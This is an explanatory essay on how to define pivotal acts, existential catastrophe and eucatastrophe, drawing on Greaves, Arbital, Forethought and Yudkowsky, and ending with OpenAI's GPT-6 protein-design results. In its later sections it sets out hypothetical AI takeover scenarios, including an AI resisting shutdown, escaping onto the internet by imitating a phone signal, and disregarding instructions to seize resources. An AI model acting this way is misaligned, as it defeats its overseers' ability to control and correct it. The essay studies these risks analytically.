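Imaging doesn't allow reasoning backwards from an effect to its cause. People can easily slip back into conditioning by doing so, for example by thinking "if they discovered that, the regime would have to be permanent".

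Imaging also deals with an objection from Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report on whether AI systems might permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith points out that if a catastrophe is just a drastic fall in expected value, then bad news can be one, such as the discovery that the universe is much smaller than people thought. Making that discovery doesn't shrink the universe, so imaging on it doesn't change the value of the future. Nor does imaging on the announcement of the Riemann proof, even though the announcement alarmed Yudkowsky.

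Greaves doesn't think everyone must accept her verdict on Secret lock-in. Calling the discovery a catastrophe probably wouldn't lead anyone to waste resources, because people can't make bad news about the regime less likely without also making good news less likely. The choice between conditioning and imaging is also part of an old dispute over Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it expected a person to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected the person also to take a visible thousand dollars. Conditioning favours taking one box, since that is evidence of the million, while imaging favours taking both, since the prediction is already made. Defenders of one-boxing note that one-boxers end up richer. They can reject imaging as a guide to choice and still use it to distinguish an event that does damage from one that only reveals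 it.

### Objective chances and events already in the past

Greaves's definition has an awkward result for events that everyone already knows about. Suppose a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and someone asks in 2023 whether that was an existential catastrophe. The evidence available in 2023 already includes the takeover, so supposing that it happened doesn't lower the expected value of the future, and the takeover seems not to qualify.

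One response is that the verdict depends on which time's evidence we use. The takeover *was* a catastrophe given the evidence available just before it, which is what the speaker in 2023 means. Greaves also notes that theories of scientific evidence face the same puzzle. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, yet the oddity still supported his theory. She expects whatever solves that puzzle to solve this one too.

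The same puzzle applies to pivotal acts. If somebody ends the acute risk period in 2030, people in 2040 will already assume they are safe, so supposing that the act happened won't raise their estimate of the future's expected value. To call the act pivotal, they have to use the evidence available in 2029.

The alternative that Greaves takes most seriously replaces evidence with objective chances, the kind of probability that Cotton-Barratt and Ord had in mind. An existential catastrophe then occurs between two times if the expected value is much lower given the chances at the later time than given those at the earlier one. This definition doesn't require supposing anything about C, because the chances change when C happens. It gives the right answer in Secret lock-in, where the chance of recovery collapses when the regime becomes permanent and doesn't change when people find out. It also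 works for past events.

It is hard to say what these chances are. If the fundamental laws of physics are deterministic, whatever actually happens always had a chance of 1, so no event ever changes the expected value of the future. Greaves answers that higher-level sciences, from chemistry to psychology, have chances of their own. On this view, a fair coin has a one-half chance of heads even in a deterministic world, and President Kennedy could have been estimating a real chance when he put the odds of the Cuban Missile Crisis ending in all-out nuclear war at between one in three and even. But there are many such sciences, and they needn't agree on the chances. Greaves leans towards evidence and imaging for that reason, though she admits that others could reasonably choose differently.

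### Existential eucatastrophe

If people in the regime with the slight chance of escape do escape, the expected value of the future suddenly becomes much higher. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an existential eucatastrophe, adapting a word J. R. R. Tolkien coined for the sudden turn for the better at the end of a fairy tale. Their main historical example is the origin of life. In Greaves's version, a eucatastrophe adds an amount "comparable to or greater than" the expected value humanity's future already had. Her examples of possible future eucatastrophes include settling space and building friendly advanced AI.

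This sounds very much like a pivotal act, and it comes with a rule for measuring size. The table applies the rule to four changes, again with a secure good future worth 100 and extinction worth 0. The last column isn't from either paper.

| Chance of a good future | Points gained | Gain as a share of existing value | Eucatastrophe? | Share of the remaining shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
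| 10% to 90% | 80 | 800% | yes | 89% |
| 50% to 51% | 1 | 2% | no | 2% |
| 80% to 100% | 20 | 25% | no | 100% |
| 1% to 2% | 1 | 100% | yes | 1% |

The first two rows are consistent with Yudkowsky, who used both cases as examples. The gain in the first is eight times the existing value of the future, and the gain in the second is one fiftieth of that value.

The two ideas differ in the third row, where an event raises the chance of a good future from 80% to 100%. This settles the outcome permanently, and Arbital's definition explicitly includes events that decisively settle a win. Yet the gain is only a quarter of the existing expected value, which is hard to call "comparable". If the gain has to at least equal the existing value, no event can be a eucatastrophe once the chance of a good future is above 50%, because there isn't enough left to gain. Greaves makes a version of this point when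 she says that if a good outcome is already close to certain, its arrival is close to being the status quo, although its failure would still be a catastrophe.

The fourth row has the opposite problem. It passes because going from 1% to 2% doubles the value of the future, but humanity is still almost certainly doomed. Greaves mentions in a footnote that one could require the gain to be many times the existing value. This would exclude the fourth row but not a rise from 0.1% to 1%, which multiplies the value by ten, a larger proportional gain than Yudkowsky's eighty-point rise.

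Arbital's informal definition therefore tests both whether an act secures a win and whether it greatly improves the odds of one. Acts that pass one test usually pass the other, but not necessarily. Existential eucatastrophe captures only the second test, and measures it in a way that lets small improvements qualify more easily when the situation is desperate.

The last column shows a measure that fits Yudkowsky's examples better. Greaves measures a catastrophe by the share it takes away of everything humanity could lose. The true mirror image would measure a good event by the share it delivers of everything humanity could still gain. By that measure, the changes in the first and third rows are very large and the other two are trivial. But going from 99% to 100% would also score 100%, and many people would hesitate to call that last percentage point pivotal. The measure also requires a fixed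 idea of the best future humanity can hope for, which is harder to define than extinction.

### Futures that are neither good nor lost

The arithmetic so far has allowed only two outcomes. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that the real range is much wider. A permanent world dictator, for example, could create almost any kind of society, from the worst possible to the best, depending on what he wanted. The paper accordingly splits the effect of an action into two parts:

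change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

Here P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript 1 means "with the action" and 0 means "with the baseline", where someone wastes the time or money instead. The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the future better if humanity avoids catastrophe.

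The two terms can have opposite signs. In the paper's example, a strong world government would remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but make the future 5% worse through authoritarian control and lost diversity. If the future without the government is worth 100, the first term is +1 and the second is −5, so the government lowers the expected value of the future even though it makes everybody safer.

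The same objection applies to pivotal acts, since some of them involve a lot of control. Suppose an act raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe to 90% but requires permanent surveillance that halves the value of the future, from 100 to 50, so the expected value after the act is 45. For someone who thought the chance was 10% beforehand, the expected value rises from 10 to 45, which is a eucatastrophe. For someone who thought it was 60%, the expected value falls from 60 to 45, and they should oppose the act.

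An event could also be a eucatastrophe without making anyone safer. In *Better Futures*, an essay for Forethought, William MacAskill (2025) puts the chance of surviving this century above 80% but expects the future, if humanity survives, to be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. If the figures were exactly 80% and 10%, the expected value of the future would be 8, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 100. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10, a gain of 25%. Doubling the value of the future in which humanity survives, from 10 to 20, would raise it to 16, a gain of 100%.

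*Beyond Existential Risk* also proposes a much lower threshold than any of these. It recommends that people who care about the long term should work on "grand challenges", events surrounded by decisions that change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. The one-point improvement that Yudkowsky excludes is a 2% change, twenty times that threshold.

### Whose evidence and whose values

All of these measures depend on probabilities, and informed people estimate those very differently. Suppose an act completely removed the danger from AI and nothing else could go wrong. By Irving's 50% estimate of that danger, the act would double the expected value of the future and just qualify as a eucatastrophe. By Amodei's reported 15–25%, it would raise that value by only 18–33%, so the two could classify the act differently even if they agreed on exactly what it does.

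Greaves accepts that the verdict is relative to an evaluator, but she wants to use the probabilities that the evidence supports, which may differ from what anyone believes. Otherwise a bad day that left someone gloomy about the future could count as an existential catastrophe. Working out what the evidence supports is the hard part. Carlsmith suggests fixing a standard, such as the view a person would hold after thinking about the question for six months. That would narrow some disagreements, but Irving and Amodei still disagree on this question after thinking about it for much longer.

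Estimates of this change depend on values as well as evidence. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that "value" means whatever people care about, so readers with different values can use the same definition and get different answers. Greaves points out that even an AI takeover that wiped out humanity needn't be an existential catastrophe if the AI went on to create large numbers of beings with very good lives. Carlsmith agrees that human disempowerment would be less bad if the AIs' future were likely to be good, but wants humanity to choose any handover deliberately.

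Some people don't think early extinction would be bad. They may give far more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness, or believe that humans do more harm to other animals than good to themselves. The inequality doesn't work for them. Suppose someone values the expected future at 10 and extinction at 20. With α at 50%, the right side becomes −5, and an event that raises the value of the future from 10 to 14 counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves acknowledges this limit and says that such people would need a different benchmark.

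A more basic worry is that the expected value of the future may not exist. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that the evidence plausibly supports probabilities so spread out over extreme outcomes that the average is undefined. If so, ranking options by that average alone can never show that one is better than another, and a pivotal act cannot raise the expected value of the future. Greaves's definitions could still hold, because she allows readers to replace expected value with whatever other measure of prospects they prefer, but they would have to find one that works.

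## Which event in a chain is the pivotal one

Measuring how much an event changes the future requires picking the event first. When an AI settles humanity's future, its action is one event in a long chain. Researchers make discoveries, a company trains a system, somebody authorises its use, the system acts, and the consequences spread. The pivotal event could be any of these, or a whole period.

### Building an AI and using it

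In Arbital's paperclip example, the existential catastrophe is *building* the AI, even though the AI turns everything into paperclips only later. In the upload example, the pivotal event is *using* the AI to upload the researchers. The brain scan on Arbital's list of catastrophes happens even earlier, before anyone has built a misaligned AI.

These choices are consistent if what matters is how much each event leaves undecided. A finished paperclip maximizer will take over no matter what anyone does next, so the future is nearly lost once it exists. An AI that can upload people leaves much more undecided, because its operators might never ask it to upload anyone.

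An example with invented figures shows which events change humanity's chance of a good future. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the uploading AI's operators order the uploads, and that humanity has a 90% chance of a good future if the uploads succeed and a 10% chance otherwise. The last column describes a less reliable AI that carries out the order half the time and otherwise does nothing.

| Chance of a good future once... | Paperclip maximizer | AI that always obeys | AI that obeys half the time |
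|---|---|---|---|
| nobody has built the AI yet | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| the AI exists | 1% | 30% | 20% |
| the operators give the order | 1% | 90% | 50% |
| the AI acts | 0% | 90% | 90% |

With the paperclip maximizer, almost the whole loss comes when the AI is completed. With the obedient AI, the order brings 60 of the 80 points gained, and the AI's own action adds nothing because everybody already knew it would obey. The unreliable AI's action brings 40 points, while the order brings only 30.

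Whether a human decision or an AI's action is pivotal depends a lot on how predictable the AI is. If the AI is obedient, the pivotal decision is made by whoever commands it. If it is misaligned and unstoppable, the pivotal decision was made earlier by the people who built it, even if they had no idea what they were building. The AI's own action accounts for much of the change in the outcome only if the AI could realistically have done something else.

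In both disasters and rescues, the pivotal event can be either building the AI or a later action. If the operators of the obedient AI were certain to order the uploads, finishing the AI would raise the chance of a good future to 90%, and giving the order would not raise it further. If a paperclip maximizer were securely confined, the catastrophe would be letting it out.

An event has a weaker claim to being pivotal when uncertain steps separate it from the outcome. Dunning (2017), in *Contingency and Determinism in Research on Critical Junctures*, repeats a warning from the sociologist Stanley Lieberson about historical explanations that rely on long paths. If each of three independent steps has a 0.8 chance of going as expected, the chance that all three do is only about 0.5. At 0.7 per step, it is about 0.3. A discovery three such steps away from saving the world is therefore worth much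 less than the rescue itself. Arbital's brain scan and nanotechnology examples avoid this problem because both lead directly to the decisive event.

An event's measured effect also depends on the starting point. The table compares each event with the moment just before it, so the changes add up to the total. Measured from before the obedient AI exists, the order makes a difference of 80 points instead of 60, because supposing that the order is given also means supposing that there is an AI to receive it. With this kind of measurement, several events in the same chain can qualify as pivotal, and there is no need to choose between them.

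### Buying time

The later step that would make a delay worthwhile may not exist. In the discussion of *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, the commenter who said that six years could be enough, given a second plan certain to work in that time, also described an open-ended delay. It would need no timetable because it could last as long as necessary, for instance until researchers had completely solved alignment. The commenter thought the acts Yudkowsky had proposed were of this kind, and preferred them because predictions that people will manage something very novel within a set number of years are often wrong.

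A calculation shows why the difference matters. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of a good future, and a second plan would guarantee one if it finished in time. The plan is equally likely to take any whole number of years from one to twenty. A six-year delay gives the plan a 30% chance of finishing, which raises the chance of a good future to 37%. A delay that can last twenty years raises it to 100%, while a six-year delay with no second plan leaves it at 10%.

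The second part of a plan can also be another delay. *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* argues that a few years or even months could be decisive, but only if the world uses them to set up a pause. That pause would need a purpose of its own. Another participant in the 2022 discussion expected alignment to become much easier once people knew what AGI looked like, but not easy enough for OpenAI to solve within the roughly six-month lead it then had over everyone else.

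In *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time*, Cederborg (2024) argues that even a permanent end to outside competition might not help for long. Cederborg imagines a group of people who repeatedly enhance their own intelligence, testing each new method on only a quarter of the group in case it has side effects. They build a limited AI that uploads them, keeps them sane and removes any threat from rival projects. This gives them unlimited time to choose a goal for a far more powerful AI that will reorganise the world. A majority can vote to launch that AI or to take away the vote of anyone whose enhancement has gone wrong.

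The most recently enhanced members then realise that the latest method has changed their values. They will lose their votes if the others find out, so they have a reason to push for an immediate launch using a popular goal that nobody has analysed properly. They are also the cleverest members and probably the most persuasive. They can argue truthfully that waiting is dangerous, because the next round of enhancement might produce somebody who hides alien values.

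Haste is dangerous because a goal can have a serious flaw that goes unnoticed for years. Cederborg's example is a version of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought better. In this version, delegates representing everyone would negotiate over what the AI does. This arrangement turned out to give extra influence to people who want to hurt others as an end in itself. People skilled enough to make an AI pursue a chosen goal won't necessarily notice such a flaw, just as an engineer who can land people on the moon may be bad at predicting how the project will affect society.

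The same pressure could arise without any enhancement. Suppose launching the powerful AI takes a two-thirds vote in a referendum, and the side with enough votes is shrinking every year. That side has a reason to act before it loses its two-thirds majority.

Cederborg's scenarios show that removing all rivals doesn't guarantee enough time, but they don't show how often time would run out. If the winners rushed into disaster in only one case in ten, shutting down the rivals could still transform humanity's prospects.

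The post was originally called "A Pivotal Act AI might not buy a lot of time". One commenter objected that an act that doesn't buy ample time isn't pivotal. Another answered that Arbital's uploaded researchers might fail too, so an act can qualify even if it *might* not buy enough time. Cederborg still changed the title, because it implied that launching the limited AI was clearly good. The launch prevents some disasters but makes someone more likely to succeed in building an AI with a terrible goal, and Cederborg thinks some goals would be far worse than extinction.

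Cederborg then offered a scenario that the old title would have suited. Dave launches an AI that shuts down every unauthorised project, just before one of them would almost certainly have killed everyone. Very soon afterwards, internal pressure forces people to choose a goal for a more powerful AI. One candidate has a hidden flaw that would lead humanity to die out contentedly over a few dozen generations, but the others are all fine. Dave's launch is pivotal because it replaces near-certain death with a good chance of success, yet it leaves hardly any time to find the flaw. Gaining a lot of time is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an act to be pivotal.

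### Declining to build

A company could also change the future by refusing to build a dangerous AI. Greaves says it is natural, though not compulsory, to distinguish an event, such as founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet, from the mere absence of one, such as never founding that settlement. Settling space could therefore be an existential eucatastrophe even if failing to settle it isn't an existential catastrophe. Greaves adds that an event that makes settlement much less likely could still be a catastrophe.

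A board's vote to cancel a training run and a government's decision to refuse a licence are both events, and it seems that either could be pivotal even though each is a decision not to do something. "Nobody ever built a misaligned superintelligence" is not an event, because it describes a whole history.

A decision to cancel an AI may still have too small an effect to be pivotal. Suppose a company is about to vote on whether to build an AI, and is equally likely to build or cancel it. Humanity's chance of a good future is 10% if the AI is built and 90% if it isn't. If nobody else can build it, the chance before the vote is 50%, and cancelling raises it by 40 points. If a rival has a 95% chance of building the same system anyway, cancelling raises the chance by only two points, from 12% to 14%. If everyone already knew that the company would cancel, the vote wouldn't change the chance at all.

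Refusals to build a dangerous AI also tend to need repeating, because a company that cancels a training run in March can start it again in June. Building a paperclip maximizer is irreversible, so it only has to happen once. A single refusal is more likely to be pivotal if it destroys the means of building the AI or commits others to refusing as well.

### Critical junctures

How much a refusal or any other choice matters depends on when somebody makes it. Political scientists who study how institutions change call the periods when choices matter most "critical junctures". *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines a critical juncture as a period in which people's choices are much more likely to affect a particular outcome than they are before or after it. The period must also be short compared with the process it sets off.

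This excludes tipping points, where pressure builds slowly until it passes a threshold. The final change may be sudden, but the outcome had been growing more likely all along, and nobody had special power over it at the end. A critical juncture doesn't have to produce any change. If people had a real chance to take a different course but restored the old arrangement, the period was still critical.

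Capoccia and Kelemen suggest one way to score how critical a juncture was:

criticalness = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ / T₀)

P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability afterwards. T₀ is the length of the juncture, and T₁ is the time from its end until the outcome. The first part of the formula, the "probability jump", is higher when the probability increases a lot and ends close to certainty. The second, "temporal leverage", is higher when a short period has long-lasting effects. The formula is meant to show what people disagree about when they argue over turning points, and historians aren't expected to calculate real scores with it.

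An increase in probability from 0.1 to 0.6 gives a probability jump of 0.33, while an increase from 0.9 to 0.95 gives only 0.05. This is one reason a decision made years before an outcome can be more critical than one made hours before it. One example is Germany in January 1933, when the decisions of about a dozen people over thirty days brought Hitler to power, although a military regime was still possible. The regime that followed lasted twelve years, 144 times as long as the thirty-day juncture.

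On Arbital's timescale, temporal leverage varies little between junctures. If the outcome is the state of the world a billion years from now, the second part of the formula is about 23 for a juncture that lasts a month and about 18 for one that lasts a decade. Which juncture is most pivotal then depends mostly on the size of the probability jump, as in Yudkowsky's deck of cards.

Suppose a crisis cuts the chance of a good future from 80% to 20%, and then somebody restores it to 80%. A simple comparison of before and after would show no change, but Capoccia and Kelemen's formula would count the recovery from 20%, so this near miss was a critical period. Searching only for pivotal acts would identify the rescue but could miss the decisions that made it necessary.

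Their other main example is from European law. The 1958 Treaty of Rome let national courts refer questions to the European Court of Justice, a provision that a low-level German customs official had suggested. Governments didn't foresee that it would send the court a steady flow of cases and help turn a set of treaties into something close to a constitution. Two famous rulings in 1963 and 1964 established the force of European law within member states. These were necessary for what followed, but Capoccia and Kelemen consider them much less critical than the referral provision, since the court would still have had the motive and opportunity to make such rulings later.

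Training the first AI with some dangerous ability might resemble the famous rulings. It could be an indispensable step that everybody remembers, but if five other companies were about to do the same, the more critical decision probably came earlier. The customs official's suggestion also shows that pivotal acts can be hard to identify in advance, because the people who made that decision didn't know how much it mattered.

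Capoccia and Kelemen also mention "nonevents" as possible critical junctures in the same history, such as when powerful governments chose not to confront the court. They evidently think an omission can count as one even if nothing visible happened.

### Necessary, sufficient and surprising

García-Montoya and Mahoney (2019), in *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, call a single event critical if it was both contingent and causally important. An event is contingent if the relevant theory or evidence didn't lead people to expect it. They measure contingency as the share of possible histories in which the event doesn't happen.

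An event's causal importance depends on how close it comes to being necessary for the outcome and how close it comes to being sufficient. Under this definition, an important event must score substantially above 50% on at least one of these measures and substantially above zero on both. Suppose the fifty uploads raise the chance of a good future from 10% to 90%. With the uploads, things go well in 90% of possible histories, so they are 90% sufficient. Without them, things go badly in 90%, so they are also 90% necessary. An event that raises the chance from 50% to 51% doesn't qualify, because it is only 51% sufficient and 50% necessary.

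These thresholds work less well if the outcome was likely anyway. An event that raises the chance of a good future from 80% to 81% is 81% sufficient and 20% necessary, which seems enough to pass. The size of the change in probability is a better guide in such cases.

Their requirement of contingency is missing from Arbital, but measuring an event by its effect on expected value has a similar result. A disaster that everyone saw coming is still a disaster, but supposing that it happens makes little difference to expected value if it was already 99% certain. If many companies are about to build the same fatal AI and nobody can stop them, most of the future's expected value has gone before the first one finishes, so the catastrophe was whatever put them in that position.

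### Points of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, makes a similar argument in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. He says that people planning their careers should care less about when AIs gain political control than about the "point of no return", the day when people trying to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it much. Work that produces results only after that day is useless to them, even if AIs don't take over for years.

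He gives three examples. In one, a superhuman AI is still safely confined, but nobody knows how to align it and other developers will soon release their own. In another, fairly weak AIs have spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition to slowing down is too strong. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made public debate so tribal that companies and governments can no longer take the danger seriously.

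A critic objected that the point of no return depends on what people can do about the danger. A falling one-kilogram ball gains about 10 units of momentum every second. If the only available net can stop 50 units, the point of no return comes after five seconds, but with a net twice as strong it comes after ten. The critic also doubted that humanity loses its influence over AI at any identifiable moment, and suggested that it may have lost a little when OpenAI launched and a little when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection.

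Kokotajlo replied that he had defined the point of no return relative to a particular "we" and the influence those people have now, so influence lost long ago doesn't count. He also wrote in his post that the loss could be gradual and might already have begun. This answers much of the objection, but his definition means two groups can have different points of no return. A government that can close data centres by force may still have options long after a small research group has none.

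Losing influence is also different from losing expected value. Suppose the chance of a good future is 50%, and a group could raise it to 70% but certainly won't. If the group then loses that ability, it has passed a point of no return, but the chance is still 50% and no existential catastrophe has occurred. If the group had been certain to act, the chance would already have been 70%, and losing the ability would have lowered it to 50%.

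Some points of no return may not be final either. The discussion of *ai timelines and points of no return* concerns a "soft" version, reached when people could still turn off powerful AI systems in theory but governments no longer have the will to do it. A commenter objected that political will comes and goes, so its absence is an odd thing to call a point of no return. Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt *AI 2040: Plan A*, the proposal he co-wrote for delaying superintelligence, and he explains why in an interview described in Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia*.

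## When an AI itself is called pivotal

Sometimes an AI's own action is the event that changes humanity's prospects most, as with the uploading AI that obeys only half the time. People may then call the AI itself pivotal. They could mean that it can cause an astronomically significant event, that it probably will, or that it already has. An AI that probably will cause such an event must be able to, but otherwise one of these claims can easily be true while another is false.

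| AI | Could it cause one? | Will it probably? | Has it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximizer in a secure vault | yes, if someone lets it out | no | no |
| Paperclip maximizer whose makers are about to connect it to the internet | yes | yes | no |
| AI that uploaded fifty researchers before its operators erased it | no longer | no | yes |
| Chess program | no | no | no |

The claims also need different kinds of evidence. Developers can test an AI's abilities before they release it. To judge what it probably will do, they also need to know its goals, its operators' plans and how well the rest of the world can defend itself. An existential catastrophe may leave nobody alive to report that an AI caused it, so anyone hoping to prevent one has to rely on evidence of what an AI can do and probably will do.

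Some systems could determine humanity's future without being intelligent. Suppose a simple missile-warning program mistakes a flock of geese for an attack and starts a nuclear war that kills everyone. The program has caused an existential catastrophe, but only because somebody put it in charge of missile warnings.

### Advanced agents

Arbital defines an advanced agent as one with enough *cognitive* capacity to cause an astronomically significant event, good or bad. This definition excludes the warning program but still includes the paperclip maximizer in the vault.

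Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* uses "advanced" as a deliberately informal term for AI systems powerful enough to need special safety methods and to be decisive on the scale of world events. Several abilities might make an AI that powerful, such as learning subjects its makers didn't build in or understanding people well enough to manipulate them.

One example is the ability to resist shutdown. To do this deliberately, an AI has to know that it runs on a computer with an off-switch, and that it will achieve less if somebody switches it off. It also has to reason backwards from a goal to the actions that would achieve it, even when those actions involve very different subjects. Arbital contrasts this with bees, which can build hives, and beavers, which can build dams. Neither can study the other's work and make a stronger dam out of honeycomb. An AI that could combine subjects might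 work out that a certain pattern of memory use in its own hardware would imitate a mobile phone signal, and use that signal to escape onto the internet.

These abilities would create a new safety problem, but they might not make an AI decisive. An AI that runs a warehouse could resist shutdown and still be too weak to threaten anyone outside the building. One commenter on the page asked whether an agent must both need special safety methods and be decisive, or whether either is enough, though only decisiveness is relevant to whether an agent is pivotal.

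How much an agent can achieve also depends on what it starts with. Arbital suggests that a strongly superhuman AI might defeat the world's combined armed forces if it had a protein synthesizer and a 72-hour head start, but might lose without the synthesizer. A claim that an AI "could" cause an astronomically significant event is therefore incomplete unless it states what equipment, access and time the AI has.

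### Permission and a known use

An AI with impressive abilities can still make little difference if its operators won't let it use them or don't know what to use them for. Arbital's *Relevant powerful agent* calls a cognitively powerful agent "relevant" if it could change the overall situation humanity faces. An agent is irrelevant if it is too weak, or if the problems it can solve and the tasks it is allowed to do wouldn't change that situation much.

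Arbital's example of a relevant agent is an AI that can design proteins, use them to develop nanotechnology and shut down other AI projects. Its programmers must also be able to reasonably know that the way it does this is safe enough to authorise. An AI allowed only to prove or disprove the Riemann hypothesis isn't relevant. An AI that can output only machine-checked proofs isn't relevant either, at least until somebody describes a theorem whose truth would transform the situation. It isn't enough to hope that someone else will think of the theorem once the AI exists.

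An AI could suddenly become relevant without changing, because someone thought of a new way to use it. Relevance is therefore a poor description of the AI itself, but asking its makers whether it is relevant is still useful because they have to explain how they would use it.

The role of permission is less satisfactory, because permission restrains only an AI that respects it. The theorem-proving AI would be highly relevant if it ignored its instructions and converted the solar system into computers, as in Bostrom's scenario. Arbital partly covers this case by adding that a powerful agent is relevant "at all" if its existence can bring about good or bad outcomes, so even an AI that nobody has authorised to do anything can be relevant if it could escape. People can therefore learn from an AI's permissions what good it might do if it obeys, but very little about the harm it might do if it doesn't.

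The page also says a better word than "relevant" might help. In everyday English, robotic trucks are relevant to humanity's future too, and the strict term was meant to exclude such cases. "Pivotal" would have been a natural replacement in 2015, but since 2021 it has implied a good outcome, which an AI's abilities don't guarantee.

### Pivotal capabilities

Arbital also applies "pivotal" to skills. Its list of advanced-agent properties includes "pivotal material capabilities", such as quickly self-replicating infrastructure, strong mastery of biology, and molecular nanotechnology (building machines out of individual molecules). An AI with enough engineering skill to develop any one of these would count as an advanced agent, even if it did badly at everything else.

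The main example has three steps. First, an AI learns to predict the shape a protein will fold into. Next, it learns to design a protein that folds into a chosen shape, which may be easier than it sounds because the AI can choose proteins whose folds are unusually predictable. Finally, it becomes good enough at engineering to use proteins to make the first molecular machines. Nanotechnology is attractive because molecular machines work very fast and atoms are perfectly uniform parts. Ordinary self-replicating factories might also be pivotal if they had enough time to multiply.

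Even an extraordinary ability may not be pivotal. Issa Rice's wiki, for example, classes dramatic progress in proving theorems as "not a pivotal capability". It also lists the difference between a pivotal capability and a pivotal act as something that still needs clarifying. The simplest distinction is that an act happens at a particular time, while a capability may never be used.

All of these terms depend on some event:

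| Term | What the AI must have | Event that makes this matter |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced agent | enough cognitive capacity | an astronomically significant event |
| Relevant powerful agent | enough capacity, plus permission and a known use if it is to do good | a way out of humanity's larger dilemma, or a catastrophe |
| Pivotal material capability | a skill in engineering or biology | quickly gaining a decisive technological advantage |

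Whether an AI counts as an advanced agent depends on which events count as pivotal. If it is unclear whether a rise of twenty percentage points in the chance of a good future is pivotal, it is equally unclear whether an AI that could cause that rise but nothing larger is an advanced agent.

Calling an AI pivotal can still be useful. Bensinger, who narrowed "pivotal act" to good outcomes, thought the idea of an AI "liable to cause pivotal events" made sense when those events included disasters. He also noted that an AI's power to save the world wouldn't give anyone the ability to align it to use that power well. However, "liable" can mean either that the AI is able to cause such events or that it will tend to cause them. A safe AI would be able to cause the bad ones but wouldn't tend to.

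### GPT-6 and protein design

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published results relevant to part of Arbital's chain. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that OpenAI's general-purpose models designed protein structures and sequences using reasoning and code. A Chinese news report on the work, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), describes two rounds of laboratory tests with a protein company called Onava.

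In the first round, GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and picked candidates to test. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, including at least one for each target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design program, reported a rate of 19%, but the comparison is rough because that figure came from a separate experiment.

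In the second round, GPT-6 changed existing proteins. It rewrote the three binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound. It also rewrote fragments of five therapeutic antibodies, and 179 of 272 (66%) still bound. In a computer benchmark where models build a protein around a specified structure, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion.

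These are good results, but they don't complete Arbital's chain. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had largely solved the problem of predicting single proteins' shapes by 2020. GPT-6 now shows skill at design, though its makers needed other models to turn shapes into proteins they could test. The experiments don't come close to the engineering step. A protein that sticks to a target can be useful in medicine, but a molecular factory needs many parts that fit together, move and make further parts.

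The reliance on specialised models makes it harder to say whose capability this is. Safety depends on what the combination can do, because an AI acting in the world could also use other people's software. Someone could still argue that GPT-6 should have to pass the test without help, since Arbital describes skills that the AI itself has. RFdiffusion had much of the same skill earlier, and nobody worried that it would take over, because it doesn't plan anything. A general model with the same skill is more worrying because it could also plan the later steps.

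### Could a weak AI carry out a pivotal act?

In 2022, Yudkowsky argued that any AI too weak to do much damage, even with bad goals, would also be too weak to carry out a pivotal act. If he is right, anyone who wants an AI to end the acute risk period has to build a dangerous agent and then make sure it acts safely.

Yudkowsky argued that once one developer has an AI that could destroy the world, others will catch up, and he guessed that there would be five more within two years. The leader therefore has to use its AI to stop all of them, including the most careless. These rivals don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as the leader. If a little help from a weak AI were enough to stop them, the leader could probably find a way to do so already. The AI must therefore do things its operators couldn't have worked out how to do, in a complicated world where its plans meet resistance.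 Yudkowsky concluded that any AI capable of this could also do terrible harm.

He added that nobody could rehearse such an act. Developers can let an AI fail at a small task a million times, but not at disabling the world's AI chips, because people would notice. The AI would have to learn in safe conditions and then behave well in dangerous ones that it had never encountered.

One way to state Yudkowsky's conclusion is to treat ability as a single scale, though this is a simplification. Let *U* be the lowest level at which an AI could carry out a pivotal act, and *D* the lowest level at which a misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A weak pivotal act is possible only if *U* is less than *D*, and he thinks *U* is at least as high as *D*.

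Others have offered further reasons to agree with him. One is that an AI able to disrupt every rival company's plans should also be able to disrupt its own company's, since that company has much the same staff, defences and data centres. Another comes from Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, which suggests that an agent powerful enough to affect existential outcomes will probably have been strongly and generally optimised, either by its makers or by itself. An exception would be an AI made by running known algorithms on vast computing power, if its makers could also keep it from modifying itself or building other agents. A commenter doubted that such exceptions would be rare, and wondered whether the limited AIs discussed elsewhere on Arbital might be among them.

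The weakest step in Yudkowsky's argument is from "people can't do this now" to "only a dangerous AI could do it". People often fail at things because they lack time, money or staff. Enough copies of an AI no cleverer than a good engineer could check a million computer systems for security flaws. With Claude's help, Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been unable to prove for more than 160 years, yet Claude doesn't appear to have the power to take over the world. Neither example is a pivotal act, but both suggest that an AI can do what people couldn't without being able to do everything else.

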